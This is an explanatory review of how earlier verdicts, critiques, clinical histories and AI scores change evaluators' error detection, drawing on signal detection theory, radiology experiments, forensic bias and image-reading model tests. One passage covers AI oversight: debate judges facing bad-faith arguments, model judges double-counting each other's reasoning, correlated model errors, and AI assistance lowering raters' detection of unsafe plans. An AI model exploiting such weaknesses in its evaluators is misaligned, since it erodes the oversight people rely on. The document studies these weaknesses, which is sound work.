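# Giving AI Evaluators Earlier Reasoning: Effects on Error Detection

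## What evaluators are given, and how error detection is measured

An evaluator is a person or a computer model that checks a piece of work for errors, such as a radiologist reading a scan, a programmer reviewing a colleague's code, or a language model grading another model's answer (a model in this role is called a judge). Usually a person or program has already examined the work, and the evaluator receives their suspicions, conclusions or arguments with the work or before it. This prior reasoning can help evaluators find errors they would otherwise miss. It can also pull their judgement towards the earlier view, or keep them from looking at anything that view does not cover.

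Suppose a developer rewrites the code that calculates discounts in an online shop and asks a colleague to review the change before it goes live. The colleague also sees two notes. In the first, the developer explains that the old version rounded the price of every item, while the new version rounds only the total, so the sums now match the invoices. In the second, an earlier reviewer wrote "looks fine". The developer is right about the rounding, but the new code also applies the discount a second time whenever a customer reloads the page, and neither the developer nor the earlier reviewer mentions this. It is not obvious whether the colleague is more or less likely to find this fault than someone who saw only the code.

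### Kinds of prior reasoning

Much depends on what the notes contain. A verdict is a conclusion without grounds, such as "looks fine", a score of 8 out of 10 or the label "safe". A rationale is an explanation, from whoever did the work, of why the work is right. When a language model did the work, the rationale is often the chain of reasoning it wrote before its answer. A critique comes from a third party and states what is wrong, usually at a particular place ("line 40 applies the discount again after a reload"). A location cue, such as "have a look at line 40", directs the evaluator to a place without describing what is there.

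An evaluator may also receive material that takes no position on the work. Context is background, such as the shop's rules on discounts or a patient's age and symptoms. Raw evidence is relevant material that the evaluator still has to interpret, such as a test log, a search result, or a passage from a source. Context can still give the evaluator a reason to suspect an error, as in "This developer's last three changes broke the site."

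These kinds differ in how much of the job they leave to the evaluator and in what the evaluator can check. If a critique points to line 40, a reviewer can read that line to see whether the critique is true, but a reviewer given only a verdict has to decide whether to trust it. In practice, evaluators tend to get several kinds together, so it takes an experiment to separate their effects. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, varied whether human raters saw an AI fact-checking assistant's search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence, and found that this affected how much raters over-relied on the assistant.

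### Catching more errors and telling them apart

Measuring how well an evaluator detects errors requires both its catch rate, the share of faulty items it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound items it flags. The catch rate is almost useless on its own, because an evaluator can achieve a perfect one by flagging every item.

The catch rate and false-alarm rate still need some interpretation, and psychologists use signal detection theory for this. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a practical guide to the theory, which assumes that each item arouses some suspicion in the evaluator. Faulty items arouse more suspicion on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap because some faults look innocent and some sound code looks odd. The evaluator flags an item when its suspicion passes a threshold. The two rates therefore depend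 on discrimination, which is how far apart the evaluator's suspicion levels are for the two groups, and on where the evaluator sets the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so the only way to raise the catch rate while reducing the false-alarm rate is to reduce the overlap.

The usual measure of discrimination is d′ (read "d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations. If z is the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1, then

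d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

and the position of the threshold, relative to the midpoint between the groups, is

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)].

A d′ of 0 means that the evaluator cannot tell faulty work from sound work. A positive c means that it is reluctant to flag errors, and a negative c means that it flags them readily. Both measures can be calculated from the hit and false alarm rates of any kind of evaluator. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies them to language models that must decide when to act, where a hit is acting when the model should and a false alarm is acting when it should not.

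Now take 100 items of which 20 are faulty, and an evaluator who checks them once without a cue and once with one.

| | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged, of 20 | 12 | 16 |
| Sound items flagged, of 80 | 8 | 24 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.37 |
| Threshold c | 0.51 | −0.16 |

The cue lowered the evaluator's threshold for flagging an item, but there is no sign that it improved the evaluator's ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. The catch rate rose by a third, so a study that reported only that figure would overstate the cue's benefit. d′ fell slightly, from 1.53 to 1.37, though with twenty faulty items a gap of that size is well within chance and doesn't show that the cue did harm. The instruction "be more suspicious" would have achieved as much as the cue, since an evaluator with the original d′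 of 1.53 that accepted a 30% false-alarm rate would have caught about 84% of the faults, or 17 of the 20, without it.

Catching four more faults along with sixteen more false alarms is a poor tradeoff in a shop's discount code but perhaps a good one in the software of an insulin pump. There are easier ways to make the same tradeoff. Mistaking a change in threshold for a change in discrimination also leads to the wrong remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. The usual cause is that the inspectors become less ready to flag items, so remedies for failing discrimination would not work. The two also recall that in 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland reported that colleagues classified the same X-ray differently, a finding later explained in part by their different thresholds.

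The measure d′ assumes that suspicion follows a normal curve in both groups, with the same spread in each, and yes-or-no answers cannot show whether it does. If the evaluator instead grades each item, say from 1 for "certainly sound" to 6 for "certainly faulty", each cut between adjacent grades serves as a threshold with its own catch rate and false-alarm rate. Plotting catch rate against false-alarm rate for all possible thresholds gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve. The area under it runs from 0.5 for an evaluator who cannot tell the groups apart to 1 for a perfect one, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen faulty item arouses more suspicion than a randomly chosen sound one. In the example, the area would be roughly 0.86 without the cue and 0.83 with it, if the assumptions behind d′ hold. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applies the theory to language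 models, notes that the area needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

These measures don't quite work for some tasks. A program can contain seven faults, and reviewers could mistakenly flag any of its several hundred lines, so there is no clear count of "sound items". Researchers can then only measure the share of planted faults that reviewers found, along with some count of what else they flagged and how serious it was.

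### When an evaluator ought to be moved

Good judgement sometimes requires a shift in the threshold, although such a shift can also be mistaken for better judgement. The reason is Bayes' rule, by which the odds after a finding equal the odds before it multiplied by the finding's likelihood ratio. *Using Bayes' rule in diagnostic testing* (Johnson, 2017) explains this form of the rule, the most convenient one, for physicians. For a positive finding, the likelihood ratio is the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The evaluator without the cue has a catch rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so its flags have a likelihood ratio of 6.

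If a shadow is six times as common in patients with a certain disease as in patients without it, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of disease by six. For a patient whose chance of disease was 10% beforehand, the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. If the patient's history had already put the chance at 30%, the odds rise from 3 to 7 to 18 to 7, a probability of 72%. A radiologist who reports the disease whenever it is more likely than not should therefore report it for the second patient but not the first, even though their images are identical. Johnson observes that a radiologist's threshold for calling an image abnormal does move with the expectation of disease, and so with the history. Researchers have tested radiology readers with and without histories for decades, and most of the studies in the review *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* favour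 supplying the history.

An earlier reviewer's comment that a change "looks fine" is evidence, and its strength depends on how that reviewer uses the phrase. If a lenient reviewer writes it on 95% of sound changes and 70% of faulty ones, a colleague who put the chance of a fault at 20% should lower that to about 16% after reading it. The same comment from a strict reviewer would justify a much larger drop. Evaluators can therefore be right to move towards the reasoning they read, so an experiment that shows only this movement doesn't show that they made a mistake.

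### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who uses an evaluator's conclusion may count the same information twice. The radiologist's 72% already includes the history, which multiplied the odds by nearly 3.9 (from 1 to 9 up to 3 to 7). The physician who receives the report has the history too. If the physician assumes the 72% is based on the image alone, adjusting it for the history multiplies the odds by 3.9 a second time and raises the probability to about 91%, without any new evidence. If the history was wrong, the report then seems to confirm a mistake it might have exposed.

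Forensic scientists have debated this problem at length. Thompson (2011), in *What role should investigative facts play in the evaluation of scientific evidence?*, imagines an analyst who cannot decide whether a smudged fingerprint is the suspect's, hears that the suspect has confessed to touching the object, and reports a match. Confessions are usually true, so the analyst is now more likely to be right. But the jury will also hear about the confession and will treat the match as independent support. Thompson calls this the criminalist's paradox because the analyst's answers improve while the court's get worse. If knowing about confessions raises an analyst's rate of false matches from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, a reported match loses 90% of its value as evidence, other things being equal.

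Thompson also describes a real case in which a Texas court convicted Josiah Sutton of rape after the victim identified him and a DNA analyst reported that she could not exclude him as a source of a mixed sample. The victim knew of the DNA result when she testified, and the analyst had known of the identification before she ran the test. Later testing excluded Sutton. Dror, Morgan and colleagues (2017), in *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, call this process a "bias snowball", in which lines of evidence that should be separate influence one another and the distortion grows.

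Double counting can also produce a false acquittal. In *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, Gebharter and Sikorski (2026) give the example of a fingerprint examiner who would have narrowly reported a match, but reports "no match" after learning that the DNA did not match. The court then has two results in favour of a guilty defendant, when it should have had a conflict to investigate. Gebharter and Sikorski note that the same argument applies to a radiologist who advises a physician.

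Many forensic scientists favour letting experts use only information that changes how probable their own evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, or if it were false. The surface on which a fingerprint was found qualifies because it affects what the print would look like, but the DNA result does not. Critics reply that this restriction makes the experts themselves less reliable, which Gebharter and Sikorski grant for some cases. Their own objection is that the rule, stated purely in terms of probabilities, fails to prevent double counting under some arrangements of cause and effect. An earlier reviewer's verdict on the same code seems to be a case of this kind. The verdict depends on how the code looks, so it is informative about the evidence and the rule allows it, even though it is the sort of information that two people end up counting twice.

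Thompson's answer depends on who makes the final decision. A medical examiner who has the last word on a cause of death should consider everything, while an analyst who reports to someone else should supply what that person cannot get elsewhere. Similarly, a reviewer who alone decides whether a code change goes live has good reason to consider an earlier reviewer's "looks fine" and judge how much weight to give it. But if a manager counts approvals, the second approval is much less useful when the second reviewer has read the first.

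### Anchoring, narrowed search and over-reliance

Bias toward earlier reasoning is hard to see in ordinary use, because that reasoning is mostly right and evaluators who follow it mostly do well. The bias shows when the reasoning is false, when it is random and so carries no information, when someone has already counted it as evidence, or when evaluators miss errors it does not mention. Being misled by false reasoning does not by itself show that an evaluator was unreasonable to trust it, since anyone who trusts a usually reliable source will sometimes repeat its mistakes.

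Anchoring is being pulled towards an earlier value or verdict more than it deserves as evidence. The colleague who goes from 20% to 16% on the lenient reviewer's word has used the evidence, but one who goes to 5% has anchored. Radiologists use the word somewhat differently. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2023) applies it to doctors who settle too early on their own first impression, and calls excessive trust in someone else's earlier report "prior report bias".

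Narrowed search is a different failure because it can occur even when the prior reasoning is entirely correct. The evaluator focuses on what that reasoning mentions and misses errors elsewhere. The colleague, for example, might check the rounding carefully but never think to reload the page. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review programs with planted faults. Those who started from a ChatGPT review stayed mostly with the lines it had commented on. Their final reviews included a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as those of developers who worked alone, even though the ChatGPT review had already identified 42% on average.

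Radiologists call a closely related effect satisfaction of search, in which finding one abnormality makes a reader more likely to miss the next. Its cause is still disputed. The original explanation was that readers feel satisfied and stop early, but the review *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* describes how the first test of this idea found that radiologists spent as long on films with several abnormalities as on films with one. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has since reported evidence of early stopping in a task where people looked for faint faces hidden in pictures of natural scenes. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) points out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked. The decision to stop is therefore always partly a guess, and a cue can influence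 it.

Over-reliance means doing worse with wrong assistance than with none, so detecting it requires splitting the items by whether the assistant was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) did this for 3,957 safety-related questions, each given to committees of three human raters. When raters saw up to three candidate answers from an AI model, each with a short rationale, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions the model got wrong, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for all of the difference. If it does, the model would have to be right about 69% of the time to leave overall accuracy unchanged, and it was right 65.3% of the time.

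These questions have become pressing for people who oversee AI systems, because much of that work now involves evaluators reading other evaluators' assessments. Developers still rely on human judgement to train and monitor their models, but the outputs have become long and hard to check, so raters are given AI assistants and critiques written by other models. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) discusses debate, in which a judge decides between the arguments of two opposing AIs, and warns that the method fails if an honest debater cannot efficiently answer arguments made in bad faith. Developers can also have model judges work in sequence, each reading what the last one wrote, which can lead them to count the same evidence twice. Even when models work separately, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Shi and colleagues found a correlation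 of 0.60 between the errors of Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini, compared with 0.41 between those of humans and models. Assistance made the human errors more like the model's. It also reduced the share of detailed unsafe plans that raters recognised as unsafe, from 89.7% to 81.2% when they saw candidate answers, and to 84.9% when a model split the task into parts and filled most of them in. Accuracy on the safe plans rose at the same time, as one would expect if raters had become less willing to flag plans.

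## Clinical histories given to radiologists

A doctor who orders a scan writes a request, and the radiologist usually reads it before looking at the images. Requests mix several kinds of prior reasoning. "Fell on right hand, tender at the base of the thumb" gives background and a location cue, "pneumonia?" is a tentative verdict, and "is the feeding tube in the stomach?" is a question for the radiologist to answer. Test, Shah and colleagues note in *Impact of Clinical History on Chest Radiograph Interpretation* that many radiologists prefer to look at the film without this information because they fear concentrating on the expected finding and missing something else.

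### How researchers test the effect of a history

In the standard experiment, the same radiologists read the same images twice, once with the clinical history and once without, weeks or months apart so that they forget the first reading. Each reader is compared with themselves, so differences in skill between readers don't affect the comparison. Schreiber used this method in 1963 with 11 readers and 100 chest films, and most of the 20 studies collected in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo et al., 2020) use some version of it.

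The order of the readings can distort the result. Loy and Irwig (2004), in *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information*, call a design balanced if readers have the history for half of the images in the first session and for the other half in the second, so that practice affects both conditions alike. Many studies are unbalanced. In *Impact of clinical history on film interpretation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 1992), four pairs of readers interpreted films from 109 patients without the history, then interpreted the same films with it a month later. The average area under the ROC curve rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but part of this improvement in discrimination may come from seeing each film a second time.

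The rest of the gain could also arise without the readers seeing more in the films. A history is itself evidence, so readers who combined it with an unchanged reading of the film would score higher. If film and history are independent evidence, and the assumptions behind d′ hold, the squares of their d′ values add up. An area of 0.75 corresponds to a d′ of 0.95 and an area of 0.84 to a d′ of 1.41, so a history with a d′ of about 1.03 would account for the whole difference. Someone who sorted the patients by history alone would then reach an area of 0.77. That is quite possible here, because Song's readers received the patient's chart along with the request. A physician who has already read the chart would not benefit from this kind of gain.

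The way these experiments judge correctness is also a problem. Test and colleagues point out that many of them count a reading as correct if it agrees with the final report in the patient's record, or with the radiologists who picked the cases. Whoever wrote the report or picked the cases will often have known the history. A reader who also knows it will tend to agree with them more, even on films where the history misled them both.

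### What the two reviews conclude

Loy and Irwig included only articles in which the same readers interpreted the same tests with and without clinical information, under otherwise identical conditions, and which reported either ROC curves or the rates of both misses and false alarms. Across the 16 articles they found, the information improved accuracy overall, in some cases by raising the detection rate without adding false alarms, and no article reported a significant loss. The gain was smaller in the ten articles that used patients' real histories than in the six that used invented but plausible ones. Unlike an invented history, which can be short, relevant and consistent with the film, the requests that reach a radiology department often have none of these qualities.

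Castillo and colleagues used broader criteria and included studies in which radiologists only rated how useful the information had been. Sixteen of their 20 studies dealt with accuracy, and most of those found an improvement. The evidence is not strong, however. The median quality score was 4 out of 9, only one study had a control group, and the methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results. Thirteen of the 20 studies date from 2002 or earlier, so the second review confirms the first less independently than one would expect of reviews 16 years apart.

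### Where to look and what to look for

Clinical histories differ widely in their effects, so an average over all of them can be misleading. Rickett, Finlay and Jagger (1992) asked seven readers to look for subtle fractures and dislocations on 50 films of injured limbs, once with a simple description such as "injured hand" and once with the exact site of the symptoms. With the exact site, correct readings rose from 253 of 350 (72.3%) to 281 (80.3%). All seven readers missed fewer injuries, and six were more accurate overall. However, overall accuracy cannot show whether the readers became better at telling injured limbs from uninjured ones. If most of the films contained an injury, accuracy would also have risen if readers had simply reported injuries more often.

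Sarwar and colleagues (2014) had seven readers check 226 foot X-rays for subtle fractures, first with a written history and six months later with a drawing that marked the painful spot. With the drawing, the catch rate rose from 67% to 73% and the false-alarm rate fell from 7% to 6%. These rates correspond to a rise in d′ from 1.92 to 2.17, with almost no change in threshold. The readers also needed slightly less time per film. Almost everyone who has a foot X-rayed for a possible fracture has a sore spot somewhere, so the mark is weak evidence of a broken bone. It mainly saves the reader from dividing attention between twenty-six bones. Berbaum and colleagues (1988) found much the same with seven readers and 40 limb films. Their readers' ROC curves improved when they knew the site of the injury.

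The cue probably has to be fairly precise to help. Von Kummer and colleagues (1996) found that telling six readers which side of a stroke patient's body was weak, which points to the opposite half of the brain, made no significant difference to how they read 45 CT scans. Half a brain is still a large area to search. The two readings were also only 30 minutes apart, so the readers may have remembered their first answers.

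A radiologist given a suspected diagnosis knows what to look for but not where. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1986), in *Tentative diagnoses facilitate the detection of diverse lesions in chest radiographs*, gave six readers suggestions that were sometimes right and sometimes plausible but wrong. Right suggestions improved detection. Wrong ones produced very few false alarms, and the readers still reported the real abnormalities as accurately as they did without any suggestion. This is the most reassuring result in the literature on misleading histories, but it comes from the only study that Castillo and colleagues excluded for low quality. They scored it 2 out of 9, judging that it measured its outcomes unreliably and left cause and effect unclear.

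Two years later the same group found that a tentative diagnosis helped readers detect complex lesions on chest films but not simple nodules, although they used a lenient significance threshold of p < 0.1. This is probably because radiologists search every chest film for nodules anyway, and nodules are small round spots that look much the same wherever they lie, so readers don't learn where to look or what to look for from a suggestion of "nodule". A complex lesion may consist of several faint signs that a reader could dismiss individually, and knowing the disease helps the reader connect them.

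Doubilet and Herman (1981) tested how much a suggestive history affects detection when the signs are faint, using seven chest films with eight subtle but unambiguous abnormalities. Readers caught 38% of the abnormalities with an unrelated history and 84% with a suggestive one. They also raised nine false alarms, all suggested by the history. The experiment used too few films to give a usable false-alarm rate, so it is unclear whether readers discriminated better or lowered their threshold for the suggested disease, though they probably did both.

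Berbaum and colleagues came closest to separating perception from inference in 1994. Nine readers interpreted 64 chest and abdominal films of children without a history, with the history before they viewed the film, and with the same history after they had viewed it. The ROC area was 0.675 without the history, 0.745 with it beforehand and 0.693 with it afterwards, and the last figure does not differ significantly from the first. About three quarters of the gain disappeared when the history came late, although readers who merely added its information to what they had seen should have gained equally in both conditions. This is good evidence that a history improves discrimination by guiding the search, but the experiment cannot rule out another explanation, that readers are slow to revise an opinion they have already formed. The two explanations have different consequences for proposals to read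 the image before the history.

The benefit of a history can disappear on ordinary chest films. Cooperstein and colleagues (1990) gave five readers 247 films and checked their answers against a standard set by 20 radiologists. The history made no significant difference to their performance on nodules, pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) or interstitial disease (scarring or swelling of the lung tissue), and it added an average of 6.5 seconds per case. Good, Cooperstein and colleagues also found no difference in another paper that year, but the teams overlapped, so the two results are not fully independent. The histories were general, and radiologists look for these three conditions on every chest film.

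### Difficult images and inexperienced readers

If a history works by guiding the search, it should help most when the finding is hard to see. Mullins and colleagues (2002) compared how often radiologists detected strokes on routine scans of possible stroke patients when the request did and did not mention stroke. On CT, where an early stroke is faint, radiologists caught 52% of strokes when the request mentioned one and 38% when it did not. On MRI, where strokes stand out, they caught about 95% either way. These were different patients, however, and those whose doctors wrote "stroke" on the request may have had larger, more visible strokes.

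*Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging* (Schön, Sinzig and colleagues, 2022) reports a test in which three radiologists looked for tumours in CT scans of 64 cancer patients and 20 people without active cancer. They read each scan twice, first with no clinical information and at least three months later with the scan request. The researchers had removed any suspected diagnosis from the requests but left the clinical background. The resident, who had one year of experience, found 64% of the primary tumours without the requests and 81% with them. The two senior radiologists each improved by about seven or eight percentage points, which could be due to chance.

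| | Catch rate without and with | False-alarm rate without and with | d′ without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarwar: painful spot marked, foot X-ray | 67%, 73% | 7%, 6% | 1.92, 2.17 |
| Mullins: stroke mentioned, head CT | 38%, 52% | 11%, 4% | 0.92, 1.80 |
| Schön: request without diagnosis, cancer CT | 73%, 83% | 8%, 2% | 1.99, 3.10 |

In each of these studies, discrimination improved and the threshold changed little. The size of the improvement in Schön's study is less meaningful than it seems, because it depends on false alarms falling from five to one out of 60 readings, and readers always received the information second. The benefit also varied by organ. Readers caught 89% of lung cancers with the request and 63% without it, but they did slightly worse on liver cancers, catching 70% with the request and 74% without it.

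Clinical information does not improve accuracy on every hard task. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, which asks whether remote radiologists do worse because they know less about the patient, cites work by Millet and colleagues in which the lack of clinical information did not reduce accuracy on abdominal CT. For chest X-rays, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which contextual information improved radiologists' performance on average. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reuses the data, which it describes as covering 227 radiologists and 324 X-rays, with each radiologist stating a probability of disease. This is stronger evidence than any of the older studies had, and it is hard to reconcile with the null results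 of 1990, unless those five readers were too few to reveal a small benefit.

### Histories that only raise suspicion

A history such as "mother had breast cancer" does not indicate where to look or any new sign to look for. In 1997, Elmore and colleagues had ten radiologists read the mammograms of 100 women, 18 of whom had breast cancer, twice, five months apart, in a balanced design. Alerting histories, such as breast symptoms or a family history of cancer, led the radiologists to recommend more follow-up tests for women who did not have cancer. Histories with nothing alarming led them to recommend fewer for women who did. Overall accuracy stayed the same. The histories shifted the radiologists' threshold for flagging in both directions, with no sign that they helped distinguish women with cancer from women without it.

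Some of that change is justified, since a family history does make cancer more likely. In *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016) tested expectations that carried no information by attaching different descriptions to the same 47 chest films, ten of which contained a lung nodule. Each of 33 radiologists read the films under two of three conditions: the patients had previously had cancer, they were applying for visas, or no history was given. Ten radiologists read the films under both the cancer and visa labels. Their median false-alarm rate was 46% under the cancer label, or about 17 of the 37 healthy films, and 30% under the visa label, or about 11. Eight of the ten had more false alarms under the cancer label. They located a median of 70% of the nodules under the cancer label and 65% under the visa label,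 and the study's measure of discrimination did not differ significantly.

A lower threshold is consistent with these results, though it should also have raised the catch rate, and ten nodules are too few to show whether it did. The evidence for the effect is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It was the only significant result among nine comparisons, and the group that read the films once as cancer patients' and once with no history did not raise fewer false alarms without the history. In an earlier experiment that the paper describes, Reed and colleagues told 22 radiologists that 9, 15 or 22 of 30 films were abnormal, when the true number was always 15. The radiologists' ROC results barely changed, although they spent longer on each film and their eyes stopped at more places when they expected more disease.

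Babcook, Norman and Coblentz (1993) give the clearest example of a history making radiologists see what isn't there, in *Effect of Clinical History on the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs*. They labelled children's chest films "bronchiolitis", an infection of the small airways, or "well child". The label was true for all the clear-cut films and half of the borderline ones. When a borderline film of a healthy child was labelled "bronchiolitis", the four readers reported significantly more signs of the disease. The label made no significant difference on borderline films of sick children. False alarms rose and the ROC curves indicated slightly worse discrimination, so the readers had lowered their threshold without becoming more accurate. Castillo and colleagues report this decline in a table, but their text lists the study among those in which the ROC area improved significantly. This error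 does not overturn their conclusion, but it is a reason to read the individual experiments as well as the tally.

Radiologists respond differently to clinical histories. Test and colleagues had six radiologists read 100 children's chest films without histories and then, six months later, with them. With histories, three readers became more likely to report an alveolar infiltrate (the white patch typical of bacterial pneumonia), and two became less likely. On average, each reader changed their mind on ten films. The history for one film mentioned "cough and difficulty breathing" and crackling sounds at the base of the left lung. After reading it, four radiologists saw an infiltrate they had not seen before, and one no longer saw one. Some readers may take a history as support for what they half see, and others as a challenge to it. If so, an average across readers can show no effect even when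 the history has affected most of them. The study measured agreement between readers and had no independent diagnosis, so it cannot show which changes were improvements.

### Wrong requests and missing questions

Leslie, Jones and Goddard (2000) had three radiologists report on 50 CT scans, first knowing only the patient's name, age and sex, and then again with the real request. Of the reports that changed, ten became more accurate. The request contained incorrect information in five cases, and in three of these the report became less accurate. This may be a sign of over-reliance, but five cases are too few to estimate a rate, and we cannot tell from them whether discrimination or the threshold had changed. Elmore and colleagues showed their radiologists five of the mammogram cases a third time with a deliberately leading false history. On average, four of the ten readers changed their diagnosis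 in the direction of the history, but only one changed a recommendation about a biopsy. Perhaps a history influences how radiologists describe an image more readily than whether they recommend a biopsy.

The harm this does in practice depends on how often requests are wrong. Lacson and colleagues (2018) compared 315 requests for spine MRI and abdominal CT with the doctors' own notes and judged that gaps or errors could have affected the reading in 135 of them, or 43%. Incomplete requests cause a different problem from false ones, because radiologists may leave out findings that nobody asked about.

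Aubin and colleagues (2010) demonstrated this with 79 neck MRI scans and six readers. The scans show the vertebral arteries, which run through the neck bones and which surgeons need to avoid. When the request listed only the patient's symptoms, none of the readers described abnormalities of these arteries. When it asked about the arteries and defined what counted as an anomaly, the readers described them in every case. Cohen and Ellett (2012) found a weaker effect in children's abdominal X-rays. Reports gave the position of a feeding tube in 134 of 141 cases when the request mentioned it, and in 4 of 13 when it did not.

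A question in the request plainly determines what the radiologist writes. It is less clear whether it determines what the radiologist sees, because radiologists may notice an unusual artery but consider it too unimportant to report. Neither study counted false alarms, so we can't tell whether the question changed radiologists' discrimination or their threshold for reporting. An unreported artery is just as dangerous in surgery whether the radiologist missed it or left it out, but the remedies differ. A checklist would fix an omission from the report, while a failure to look calls for a directed search.

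### Image-reading models given true and false histories

Vision-language models, which are AI models that take both images and text as input, allow experiments that would be hard to run on radiologists. Researchers can falsify hundreds of histories, or remove the image to see how much the text alone determines the answer.

In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) gave ten such models 240 chest X-rays and asked them to choose one of 12 findings. The models received the X-rays with no text, with the doctor's original indication for the scan, or with a version that a radiologist had rewritten to imply a different finding. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and the average for all ten.

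| Model | Image alone | True indication | Misleading indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 37.1 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3 | 30.8 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2 | 31.7 | 20.4 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B (specialised in chest X-rays) | 35.8 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.7 | 26.2 | 12.9 |
| Average of all ten | 23.7 | 29.9 | 18.2 |

On average, a true indication raised accuracy by about 6 points and a misleading one lowered it by about 5.5, so indications would help the models overall if roughly half or more were true. They would not help InternVL3-8B, because true indications did not improve its accuracy and misleading ones halved it.

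Lee and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases that a model had got right from the image alone. Misleading indications overturned 45.6% of these correct answers, but true indications overturned 31.3%, so much of the damage comes from adding any text at all. The true indications were real clinical notes, and some may not have pointed clearly to the right finding. The content of the misleading indications still mattered. On average, 64% of the errors they caused matched the finding that the text implied, compared with the 9% expected from a random choice among the 11 wrong answers. The models answered with a single letter and little or no reasoning, and their accuracy was so low that some of the overturned answers must have been lucky guesses. They had to choose one of 12 findings, a task with no flagging threshold, so these results show only how the text influenced that choice.

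*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects. Eight models judged whether 1,000 chest X-rays were normal. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with the patient's own text and 18% of the time with text from a patient whose condition was the opposite. It scored 83% with the patient's text and no image, and 67% with the image and no text. A model that ignored the image and always followed the text would score 83% with the right patient's text and 17% with the opposite patient's, which nearly matches GPT-5's results.

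Following the text was still a reasonable policy. If the text is right 83% of the time, the image is right 67% of the time, and the two are independent, the text will be right in about 71% of the cases where they disagree. GPT-5 failed because the experimenters had made the text wrong every time, and it had no way to detect this. The text was also unusually informative for a history. It seems to have contained much of what a radiologist's report would, so the experiment was more like giving GPT-5 someone else's reading than a list of symptoms. The more worrying results are that the image added nothing to the text even when both were right, and that telling GPT-5 to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

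Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found similar neglect of the image in systems that were given no history. They asked several systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Four others used the image, but kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped it for one with the opposite label. A medical model given only the question text scored 55.3%, higher than two of the systems that also had the image. A model's accuracy with a history is therefore poor evidence that it used the image, and the Song calculation suggests the same caution about people.

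The strongest models cope well with text that has little to do with the question. Restrepo and colleagues placed up to five invented earlier reports before the current case. The reports covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and a previous chest X-ray, and all were written to suggest the opposite of the right answer. GPT-5 fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA 1.5, a smaller and older model, fell from 79% to 66%.

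## Earlier readings, reports and AI scores given to radiologists

A clinical history describes the patient but does not interpret the image. Radiologists often also receive another reader's judgement of an image, such as a colleague's report on last year's scan or an AI program's score for today's. These judgements are usually right, so ignoring them would waste useful information. But a radiologist who simply adopts one has not given the patient a second reading.

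### A random number presented as a colleague's estimate

*Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* (Branch, Santana and Hegdé, 2022) measured how much worthless verdicts influenced 27 radiologists at meetings of the Radiological Society of North America. In the first study, 12 radiologists each judged 12 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Before each mammogram, a screen displayed a percentage for two seconds. The radiologists believed it was a colleague's estimate of the chance of cancer, but a computer had picked it at random. Before seeing the mammogram, they entered their own first estimate with a slider. The mammogram then appeared, with a viewing limit that ranged from 0.2 to 60 seconds, and they entered a final estimate.

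The radiologists' first estimates had a correlation of 0.68 with the random number. This was hardly a mistake, since they knew nothing else about the mammogram. Their final estimates are more troubling because they had an area under the ROC curve of 0.46, which is no better than guessing.

Branch and colleagues ran a second study to check whether the mammograms were too hard. In it, 15 other radiologists judged six mammograms with a random number and six with a blank in its place. The ROC area was 0.48 with the number and 0.71 without it, so the radiologists could detect some of the cancers when they were given no estimate.

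The readers had good reason to give the number some weight, because they thought a colleague had read the mammogram. Giving any weight to a random number lowers accuracy, but reasonable trust would not lower it this much. If a reader with an ROC area of 0.71 averaged their own impression with a random number that varied just as widely, the area would fall to about 0.65, under the assumptions behind d′. For it to fall to 0.48, the reader would have to disregard the mammogram almost completely.

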